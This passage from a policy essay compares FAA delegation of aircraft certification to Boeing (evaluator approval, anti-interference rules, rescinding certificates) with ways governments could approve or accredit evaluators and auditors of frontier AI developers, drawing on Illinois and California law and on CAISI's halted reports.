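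Industry experience is worth these risks if an institute makes recruits sell their shares and mixes them with people from intelligence, universities and other backgrounds. Secondment is harder to defend, because the company keeps its influence over the person throughout. Stein and colleagues suggest that a testing team could include senior representatives of the developer alongside officials and independent experts. These representatives could explain how a model works and help collect evidence. But if they also judged the results, they would be doing a unit member's job without the formal approval and supervision that the FAA applies to such company employees.

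### Staffing since 2023

Britain has built its own expertise since 2023. UK AISI grew from a taskforce into an organisation whose staff can test the strongest models themselves. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. It relied early on people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but has still found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Keeping such people is probably getting harder, because a company whose value has risen two-hundredfold can offer shares that no civil service salary can match.

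The American centre, by contrast, still has the $10 million it started with, though it now has agreements with five developers instead of two. It has lost two directors and other staff in 2026, and its acting head also runs the whole of NIST. The developers did not cause this. The administration chose the directors and removed one, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. But with five companies to test and too few people to do it, the centre will be increasingly tempted to take the companies' word for their results.

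## Evaluators chosen by the company and approved by the regulator

A regulator that is short of staff can leave work to a company's employees and still decide which employees may do it. It is probably close to the truth that Boeing picked the engineers who approved the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, but Congress changed the rule in December 2020. For anyone chosen since 1 January 2022, the company proposes the employee and the FAA accepts or refuses.

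### What happens to an application

Section 44741 of the U.S. Code's transportation title applies to ODA holders that design aircraft, engines, propellers or other aircraft equipment. If one of them wants an engineer to make findings about flight-control software, for example, the engineer can be its own employee, a contractor, a consultant or someone who works for a supplier.

The company applies to the FAA with evidence that the engineer meets the minimum qualifications. The FAA sets these qualifications after considering what it requires of its own staff in similar jobs. They cover technical skill, knowledge of the regulations and of system safety, and any recent record of serious enforcement action. The engineer must also be of "good moral character", a requirement the FAA already applies to airline pilots.

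The FAA has 30 days from receiving the application to decide. If it approves the engineer, it confirms this by letter. If it refuses, the company may apply again, but the FAA must make sure that the reasons for the refusal no longer apply or now matter much less.

The FAA can let the company put engineers to work conditionally before approving them, for up to 30 days from the date of the application. The company must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the organisation. It must also have checks on the reliability of decisions made by engineers working conditionally. If the FAA rejects an engineer, the FAA must review every decision the engineer made in the meantime and approve or disapprove each one.

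The FAA may rescind even full approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. It must offer a way to appeal, but the courts cannot review the outcome. The law also forbids the FAA from letting a company grant this approval.

### The rule before 2022

That last ban reversed the FAA's earlier plan, set out in *Order 8100.15B* (2013), for companies "ultimately to select ODA unit members" without the agency's agreement. Under the order, a company told the FAA which people it wanted to appoint, and FAA staff searched their records for signs of poor judgement or a lack of integrity. For at least two years after a company received its ODA, the FAA also reviewed its choices. After that, the agency expected to stop reviewing them unless the company had appointed too few people to judge by or had a documented record of problems.

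The order also let candidates count experience inside a delegated company instead of direct work with the FAA. An engineer at a well-established ODA holder could therefore start signing for the FAA before anyone at the agency had assessed their qualifications.

The FAA introduced the new approval procedure in a policy memo dated 15 October 2021. The FAA's *Crosswalk* lists the memo among the policies later incorporated into a full revision of the order, *Order 8100.15C* (2025), issued on 1 October 2025. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers* (2025), companies have 12 months from the order's effective date to submit new procedures manuals, and FAA staff have 15 months from that date to approve them. If the order took effect on the day it was issued, the last manuals are due for approval around the start of 2027, six years after Congress passed the law.

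It is hard to tell whether the change has produced better unit members, because there appear to be no public figures on approval times or rejections. Congress requires the FAA to brief two of its committees on whether it meets the 30-day limit, why it rejected any candidates, and what staffing problems it has had. These briefings were due every 90 days at first, and a 2024 amendment made them twice-yearly until September 2028. But the law does not require the FAA to publish what it tells the committees.

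The law also required the FAA to review everyone already serving as a unit member at the makers of large airliners, and to finish within 18 months of starting. If most of the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA organisation counted as unit members, the FAA would have had to complete about 80 reviews a month for Boeing alone. Congress authorised $3 million a year for the whole approval scheme.

Reviews at that pace can catch a missing qualification, but they reveal little about how an engineer will respond when a manager presses for a quick signature. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cites "continued reports of undue pressure" on unit members. Those reports came from the inspector general, an expert panel and the committee's own report on whistleblowers. Protecting unit members from such pressure after they are approved requires separate rules.

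### Two designs for AI

An AI institute could copy this arrangement by approving evaluators who work inside a developer, or it could accredit outside auditors for developers to hire. No government is known to have tried the first design, but Illinois and California have each enacted part of the second.

| | FAA unit member | Approved evaluator inside a developer | Outside auditor under Illinois law | Verifier under California law |
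|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Manufacturer | Developer | Developer | Usually the company under assessment |
| Who selects? | Manufacturer proposes, FAA approves | Developer proposes, institute approves | Developer alone | State designates verifiers, company picks one |
| Who may dismiss? | Manufacturer; FAA can rescind approval | Developer; institute can withdraw approval | Developer, by hiring another firm the next year | Company; state can end the designation |
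| To whom is the duty owed? | FAA, during delegated work | Developer, unless a contract or law adds the institute | Developer as client, within independence rules set by the state | Company as client, within the state's criteria |

Like the company's own testers, an approved evaluator working inside a developer would have early access and inside knowledge but would depend on the company for their career.

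The weak point of this arrangement is the evaluator's duty to the regulator. The FAA describes Boeing's ODA unit as an "independent group within the company that represents the FAA", and that description has some legal basis because a unit member's signature counts as a finding for the agency. An AI evaluator would have no such duty to a government institute unless someone created one, for example through a contract requiring the evaluator to send results to the institute and the company at the same time.

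Dismissal matters almost as much. The FAA's 2013 order required a company that removed a unit member because of how they had done their delegated work to tell the FAA and pass on the person's contact details. An institute could easily borrow this rule. A developer could agree to it voluntarily, and the institute could then call the evaluator and ask what had happened.

The six METR staff with employee-like access at Anthropic come closest to this design, but they work for METR and no public body approved them, so they are more like outside auditors.

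### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations.

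Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. In return, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

The law requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't appoint anyone to check this beforehand. The company under audit is therefore the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. The state attorney general can sue later if a developer fails to get a proper audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about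 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

The audit is also narrower than a safety test. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on managing catastrophic risk, mainly whether it has written, published and followed a framework for doing so. The auditor doesn't have to test a model again, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

State officials will see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted version and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Yet the law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected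 officials to obtain some.

An institute that accredits auditors would do better to make full access to their reports a condition of accreditation from the start. Without a right like the FAA's to inspect the work behind a signature, the institute would be vouching for auditors it could not check.

### California designates the verifiers

California did nearly the reverse in September 2026 with SB 813, a law that sets up a way to approve verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing these organizations, taking account of failings such as false statements in an application, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

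A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help develop the criteria. Developers will therefore have some say over who qualifies to examine them. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

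Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It accompanies SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework but does not require an outside audit of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust outside verification, the state risked enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

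*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, takes a more favourable view. It defends the basic arrangement, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what they disclose. It calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organisations able to do the checking. It also treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. That choice matters particularly for auditors, because a vague promise gives them almost nothing to check.

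The report's list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. By publication, one member of the writing group had joined Anthropic and one adviser had joined OpenAI. Any body that accredits auditors will have to draw on people with similar careers, so it will need rules about how recently an auditor may have worked for a developer.

Other governments are considering versions of the same idea. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the verifiers that large developers hire. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to use licensed auditors. Virginia has told state officials to study whether such a system would work.

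### Paying the auditor and setting the depth of the audit

Illinois and California both ban paying auditors fees that depend on the audit's result, which stops the most blatant kind of bribery. But an auditor that wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

An evaluator that forgoes a fee can still depend on the developer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, an attack involving OpenAI's own agents, used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits free, and that METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Without OpenAI's help, the work would have been hard for an evaluator that lacked a large budget.

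Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois state agency can charge large developers a share of what it costs to run the law. A government could likewise collect money for audits from all the developers and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still bear the cost, but none could reward or punish a particular auditor. Aviation has never done this, since manufacturers still pay their own unit members.

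Accreditation also has to specify which audits an auditor is qualified to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if somebody is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard elsewhere, such as extensive use of non-public information. METR has since had access to far more of that information at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation. An institute could accredit a small firm for the lowest level and reserve the higher ones for organisations with the staff and security to handle a developer's secrets.

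### Thirty days to approve and thirty days to test

The FAA's timetable would not work for AI if an institute approved evaluators separately for each release. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model on 1 March and plans to release it to trusted partners on 31 March, the longest review window the executive order allows. The developer applies on the first day to have an evaluator approved. If the institute takes the full 30 days to decide, the approval arrives on 31 March, with no time left for testing. If the developer had offered only ten days, its partners would have had the model for almost three weeks before the institute decided.

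Conditional service would let the evaluator start on 1 March. But if the institute rejected the evaluator on 31 March, the institute would have to recheck a month of work on the day of the model's release, which it would have no power to delay.

Approval therefore has to carry over from one release to the next. The institute would approve each evaluator once for a type of work, such as testing for biological or cyber risks, and the developer would choose from the approved list for every release. At launch, the institute would only need to check whether anything had changed, such as whether the evaluator had helped to train the model.

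Standing approval also takes much less work than approving evaluators for each release. Stein and colleagues estimated that, at the low end, ten people would spend a month trying to draw dangerous abilities out of one new model. At that staffing level, a developer with six releases a year would have to file 60 applications if every evaluator needed fresh approval for each release, but only ten, plus any for replacements, if approval carried over.

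The drawback of this arrangement is that an evaluator's knowledge goes out of date. The FAA's 2013 order required unit members to retrain at least every two years, which is not often enough when developers release new models every few months. An institute would probably need to renew approvals each year and use its power to withdraw them between renewals.

### What an institute without legal power can lend

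A serious objection to all of this is that UK AISI has no authority to lend, whereas the FAA lends a unit member part of its own. If UK AISI approved an evaluator inside OpenAI, the evaluator's findings would have no more legal force than before, but OpenAI could advertise that a government institute had vouched for its testers. UK AISI has always refused to designate systems as safe, and approving the people who do would come uncomfortably close to doing so itself. California's SB 813 evidently addresses the same danger by requiring the state to publish a prominent notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model.

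This objection is strong against approved evaluators inside developers, who would resemble unit members in every way except authority. It is weaker against accrediting outside auditors, because accreditation is a judgement about competence, and someone other than the institute can impose the consequences.

A government department could refuse to buy a model that had no report from an accredited auditor. This needs no new regulator, but it affects only companies that want government customers. A developer could also agree in a contract with the institute to accept accredited auditors, in return for fewer duplicate tests or quicker reviews. The institute could enforce the contract, but the developer could decline to renew it. SB 813 offers another incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, evidence that the company was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but does not decide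 the case.

State law gives this arrangement its firmest basis, and the laws in Illinois and California would complement each other. Illinois requires an audit but does not approve auditors. A developer there could use a designation from California, which approves auditors but does not require audits, as proof of its auditor's competence. However, California's deadline for settling its requirements is the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first developers may have to hire auditors before California has designated any.

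Illinois also lets a developer comply with most of the law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent. A developer that chooses this route breaks Illinois law if it fails to follow the federal document, so even voluntary guidance from CAISSI could become binding on it. CAISSI would first have to write guidance with audit and incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's, under an administration that, as Levi and colleagues note, strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers.

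## Reporting lines and rules against interference

After the FAA approves an engineer as a unit member, a manager at the company still influences the engineer's workload and pay. The December 2020 act in which Congress gave the FAA its say over who may serve also made it unlawful for managers at airliner makers to interfere with the delegated work.

### What the law counts as interference

Section 44742 of the U.S. Code's transportation title defines two kinds of interference. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment, berating or threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to improperly influence a unit member's work. The second is other duties that conflict with the delegated ones, regardless of intent.

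If a manager threatens a unit member with a bad review unless she signs off on a seat test by Friday, that falls under the first part. If the manager politely gives her so much ordinary design work that she has only an hour left to read a long test report, that could fall under the second.

The ban is narrower than the definition. It applies only to supervisory employees of an ODA holder that makes transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. It doesn't cover a colleague with no supervisory role, or a supervisor at an engine maker. Each violation carries a civil penalty under a general provision elsewhere in the Code. The basic maximum for an individual is $1,100, before adjustment for inflation, which is unlikely to deter a manager under pressure to deliver a late airliner.

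A separate FAA regulation requires every ODA holder, whatever it makes, to protect its unit members from conflicting duties and other interference. If a company fails to do so, the FAA can suspend or end its delegation.

### The route a complaint takes

By law, a unit member at an airliner maker must promptly report interference to an office the company designates, so Boeing is the first to investigate a complaint against one of its managers. The office then sends the FAA the results of its investigation, along with any action taken and any mitigating factors.

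The FAA filled in the details through a series of one-year notices that began in September 2022, almost two years after the act. The third, N 8100.19, was the FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024). It extended the procedures to all ODA holders and set a timetable:

1. The company tells the FAA team that oversees it within two business days of learning of an allegation.
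2. It finishes its investigation within 30 calendar days and reports the result within another 15.
3. The FAA team has 30 days to propose accepting or rejecting the report. It sends the proposal to the Interference Review Team, an internal FAA group that checks whether the facts support a finding of no interference.
4. The review team has 30 days to respond, and the overseeing team then has 15 days to give the company the FAA's answer.

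Without extensions, this can take 120 days, and the unit member may work for the manager in question the whole time. Unit members may also complain directly to the overseeing team or to the FAA's hotline. The FAA can then ask the company to investigate, so the complaint may still end up with the employer, but the company can't prevent the FAA from hearing about it.

The notice treats reprisal as a form of interference. It lists changes to a person's employment status, pay, duties, work location or retention status, and it protects people who were only considering a report. Senior managers must sign a statement that they will protect unit members from reprisal and that the FAA may investigate it.

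The company must also survey every unit member anonymously once a year, asking whether they know of any unreported interference. A worrying answer does not automatically lead to a full investigation. Two earlier notices did require one, but the FAA later described that requirement as an error.

A shorter rule may matter more from day to day. Under section 44736(f) of the U.S. Code, neither the FAA nor an ODA holder may prohibit a unit member from communicating with FAA staff or seeking their advice, or stop FAA staff from talking to a unit member. At makers of large airliners and their engines, each unit member has an assigned FAA adviser to call. The notice lets a company set out a preferred internal process for getting guidance, but the company can't forbid a unit member to contact the agency "for any purpose". A unit member who wonders whether the FAA has understood a late design change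 can therefore ask without making an accusation.

Notice N 8100.19 expired on 7 September 2025, 24 days before the FAA issued its revised order on delegation. The FAA (2025) says the revision incorporates policy under the 2020 act, and PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* lists the protections against interference and the right to communicate among the revised order's contents. The FAA had planned to leave the Interference Review Team out of the order and keep it under the notice, so the team's formal basis since the notice expired is unclear. The ban on interference also became part of unit members' yearly ethics training, under the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026).

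### Evidence from Boeing before and after the ban

Boeing surveyed its own unit members in 2016, while the MAX was in flight testing and four years before the ban. The House committee's investigators reported that 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

These figures are alarming, but they measure perceptions and can't show how many approvals suffered. The people who replied may also not have been typical, since those with a grievance might be keener to answer and those afraid of their managers might not reply. There is no obvious later figure for comparison. FAA teams send the agency's ODA office a quarterly count of interference reports, but the notice doesn't provide for publishing it.

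The best evidence from after the ban comes from an expert panel that Congress ordered in the 2020 act. Its 24 members included people from NASA, the FAA, labour unions, airlines and other ODA holders, as well as two independent engineers and a lawyer. If a majority agreed, they could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. The panel's February 2024 report drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

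The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture, and it found that some employees doubted the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its ODA unit. The panel concluded that the new reporting lines had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members through their salaries and their furlough ranking, which helps determine who goes first when the company cuts jobs.

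The panel assessed whether retaliation was possible and whether staff feared it, rather than counting cases. A finding needed the support of only ten members, fewer than half, though a recommendation needed 18. Even so, the conclusion about pay is hard to dismiss, because it follows from the basic design. The FAA's notice forbids a company to cut a unit member's pay in reprisal, but the company still sets that pay and can easily give another reason for a small raise.

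In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of these concerned quality control in the factories that build the 737. But the FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply.

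A proposed penalty is an accusation, which Boeing could contest or try to settle. The FAA also announced a single total for all the violations, so it is hard to tell from the sum how seriously the agency took the pressure on the unit member. If the allegation is right, a company employee was still pressuring a unit member about three years after Congress acted. It would also mean that the unit member had reached an independent judgement and that the FAA found out about the pressure, so the rules seem better at exposing pressure than at preventing it.

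### Can a developer's safety tester call an institute?

At an AI developer, the closest counterpart to a unit member is an employee who tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. The main AI laws protect whistleblowers, but none gives these employees a general right to talk to a government institute.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act on it, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic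 risk requires, among other things, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. Like the aviation rule, this makes the company the first investigator, but the aviation rule also requires the company to send its findings to the regulator.

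A tester in San Francisco might think her company ended a biological weapons test too early. She could take strong evidence of a catastrophic danger to CAISSI, which probably counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53 because it is part of a federal department. But SB 53 does not clearly protect her if she only wants to ask whether CAISSI's own testers would have given the model more time. It would protect her even less if she called UK AISI, which is not an American authority. A unit member at Boeing could routinely ask the FAA the equivalent question.

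European law covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has expressly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, contractors and job applicants. They can report directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The directive covers only reports of legal breaches, so it may not protect someone who raises a technical concern that involves no breach.

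Britain's general whistleblowing law, from 1998, makes it easiest to report to the employer or to a body on an official list. The list consists mainly of regulators, and UK AISI doesn't regulate anyone. A tester at Google DeepMind in London who reported a concern to the institute would probably have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would give federal protection to people who report AI security vulnerabilities and violations, which would help staff outside California.

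Contracts can discourage people from speaking long before any of these laws applies. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry. An employee who has signed a similar agreement may not know whether a technical conversation with a government tester would break it.

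An institute could fix much of this without a new law. Its access agreement with a developer could state that neither side will stop the company's safety staff from speaking to the institute's testers about the model under test. It could also name a contact on each side, as the FAA does with its advisers. Developers are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, but a confidentiality duty on the institute's staff would largely address that. The promise would last only as long as the agreement, but an engineer could cite it when a manager objected.

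### What developers can do to an institute's report

Protecting people inside the company helps only if the institute can use what they tell it. A developer has good reasons to see a draft report before publication. It can correct factual errors, and it may need time to fix a weakness that the report would reveal to attackers. Those reasons justify a short delay and the removal of some technical detail, but not a right to change the institute's conclusions.

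The institutes' agreements with developers are mostly unpublished, so it is hard to know which of these rights developers have. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. A reader of a CAISI report therefore can't tell whether the developer could have asked for a passage to be removed.

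METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its assessment suggests a better minimum standard. An institute with that right could keep a company's secrets and still tell readers that material had been removed.

### The halt in CAISI's reports

The best-known restriction on an institute's findings came from its own government. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the new executive order took effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public would see.

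The Associated Press was still reporting in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, although officials had finished the order's testing framework at the start of August. A pause until then could plausibly be explained by the classified tests of models' hacking abilities that the order set up, since officials might have wanted to decide what was safe to publish before CAISI published more.

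Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House's national cyber director and its head of science policy on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the centre's published work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

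In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan required the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", which lets officials decide never to publish them. Khanna asked the department to justify the halt by 1 September.

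### What the centre has published since

The halt was not complete, because CAISI still released a 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The report is dated 8 July, after the Journal's story, and was released on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall, the model was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI also found it potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. These favourable findings indicate that CAISI is not limited to publishing bad news about China.

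The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out later the same month. A gap of about four months seems to have followed. NIST's page for the centre had been updated with the new name it received in the autumn, but still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment under news.

On 24 November, CAISSI published a draft NIST guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user. A tester might measure it by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory task and letting only one group use the model. The guide could improve everyone's testing, but it covers method and doesn't include the centre's findings on particular models.

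The institute has also changed which models it evaluates. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of American models. The individual model evaluations that NIST has listed since the centre was renamed in 2025 are of Chinese developers' models, as are the two from July 2026. Some of this change predates the halt, so the June instruction can't explain all of it. CAISI now has agreements to test five American developers' models, but the model reports it publishes are about companies it has no such agreements with.

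Developers may well be content with this, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

### Reporting to the White House

In the November Associated Press story, published by ABC News, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

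Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding. A reasonable counterargument is that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. CAISI has a very small budget and no permanent director, and even an independent agency can achieve nothing if senior officials ignore it.

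UK AISI publishes its findings on leading American models, even though Jade Leung works for both the institute and Downing Street. In July it also published an account of its own failed safety precautions. Ministers could hold a report back, since the institute sits inside a government department, but its record so far gives little sign that they do.

The American arrangement is more worrying for two reasons. Leung's double role is public, but CAISSI's new reporting line is informal, so there may be no document that sets out what the White House can ask for or change. The new reporting line also followed a halt in publication, whereas Leung's role came with a promise to publish. The extra money had not arrived by November.

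### Pressure that the aviation rule doesn't cover

Copying section 44742 would not have helped CAISI. The section restrains supervisors at a manufacturer, but it doesn't bar the transportation secretary or a White House official from pressing the FAA to approve an aircraft. It also doesn't require the FAA to publish what its unit members find. The right to communicate in section 44736(f) binds the FAA as well as the company, but it covers conversations between them, not statements to the public.

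Federal whistleblower law protects most civil servants, including government scientists, who disclose the censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe that the censorship involves or will lead to lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public. An official whose report on a model has merely been delayed for three months would struggle to show that any of these conditions applied. The law also does not generally cover public disclosure of classified material, and the NSA's tests under the executive order are classified.

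The law that created the Boeing expert panel provides a more useful model. It required the FAA to publish the panel's report on its website within five days of receiving it, including any dissenting views. This prevented the FAA from withholding a report that criticised its own oversight, and the panel's majority from leaving out a minority's objections.

Congress could write a similar duty for CAISSI into a bill such as the FRONTIER Act. Five days would be too short for a report on a model's hacking abilities, since the developer may need weeks to fix what the testers found. A limit of perhaps 60 days would leave time for that, and it would apply to both the developer and the White House. Officials could still remove classified or dangerous details, but they would have to disclose the removal and give a general reason for it.

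UK AISI could adopt the same rule as a published policy without waiting for Parliament, though a later minister could drop it just as easily.

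## Decisions the regulator keeps for itself

A duty to publish findings protects them only once they have been made. Aviation law also limits which findings the FAA may delegate to a manufacturer and lets the agency take delegated work back. An AI institute has no delegated authority to take back from companies, but it must still decide which tests to trust them to run.

### What section 44702(d) allows

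Under section 44702(d) of the U.S. Code (*Issuance of certificates*), the FAA may delegate the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires to a qualified private person or an employee that person supervises. It may also let them issue the certificate.

The FAA may rescind a delegation "at any time for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate". It may also reconsider a delegate's decision, either on its own initiative or at the request of someone affected. If the FAA finds the decision unreasonable or unwarranted, it must change or reverse it.

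In December 2020 Congress added a restriction on what the FAA may delegate for any "critical system design feature" of an airliner. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or in combination with others, could lead to conditions the FAA defines as hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment for such a feature until it has "reviewed and validated any underlying assumptions related to human factors". The restriction does not apply to matters the FAA determines are routine tasks.

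This restriction lasts only until the FAA has validated the assumptions about how people will behave. After that, Boeing's unit members may make the findings even for a system whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as hazardous, so the restriction would have covered it. Before delegating approval of the software in September 2016, the FAA would have had to validate the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. That might well have exposed the lack of evidence for the figure. But Congress did not define "validated", and FAA inspectors at the time shared Boeing's belief that pilots would recognise the fault. The restriction also doesn't require the FAA to repeat its review if the company later changes the design, so the agency still has to find out about the change.

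### Taking back Boeing's certificates

The FAA has most visibly taken back delegated authority over issuing airworthiness certificates, which involves the final check on each finished aircraft, not the approval of its design.

The FAA and Boeing used to share the job of issuing certificates for the 737 MAX. On 26 November 2019, eight months after the second crash, the FAA told Boeing that it would now issue every MAX certificate itself. One reason was a backlog of undelivered aircraft that the FAA had not considered when it delegated the work. Boeing had kept building the MAX while the FAA barred deliveries, and Fortune (2019) quotes an analyst's estimate that 386 new ones could be in storage by the end of the year. To regain the authority, Boeing had to show, among other things, "fully functional quality control and verification processes" and stable delivery procedures (AIN, 2019).

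In February 2022 the FAA did the same for the 787, because of production defects. According to AviationPros' *When Boeing 787 Deliveries Resume, FAA Will Certify Each Plane Itself*, Boeing had to build aircraft that consistently matched the approved design, produce a robust plan for reworking those in storage, and stabilise its deliveries. None of the conditions for either aircraft set a numerical threshold, so the FAA had to judge for itself when Boeing had met them.

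The FAA returned the authority in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA 2025). Boeing regained the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. According to the FAA, the two sides' findings on production quality had been "comparable" over eight months. Boeing had kept its ODA throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three years in 2025.

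On 3 August 2026 the FAA approved the design of the MAX 7, a shorter version of Boeing's 737 MAX. The agency said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). "Directly reviewed" could mean that members of Boeing's unit did some of the work first, which the 2020 restriction allows.

### What the alternating weeks could prove

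Alternating weeks were a sensible way to compare the two sides. The same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so quality should have been about the same, and lenient inspectors would probably have reported fewer problems. The sample was also fairly large. Shepardson reports for Reuters that the FAA raised its production cap for the MAX to 42 a month in 2025. At that rate, eight months would yield 336 aircraft, or at most about 168 for each side.

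But the comparison could not measure how often Boeing's inspectors would have missed a problem that the FAA's inspectors caught, because each side certified different aircraft. The FAA's announcement gave no figures for the findings. Boeing also had good reason to be strict during the trial, because it knew which weeks it was certifying aircraft and stood to regain that authority.

Boeing and the FAA could also have missed the same defects. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of Boeing's production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Airlines fly some 787s that Boeing certified and others that the FAA certified, so the missing records alone do not show that either did worse. But a final inspection is poorly suited to finding that someone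 skipped a check, or failed to record it, much earlier in production.

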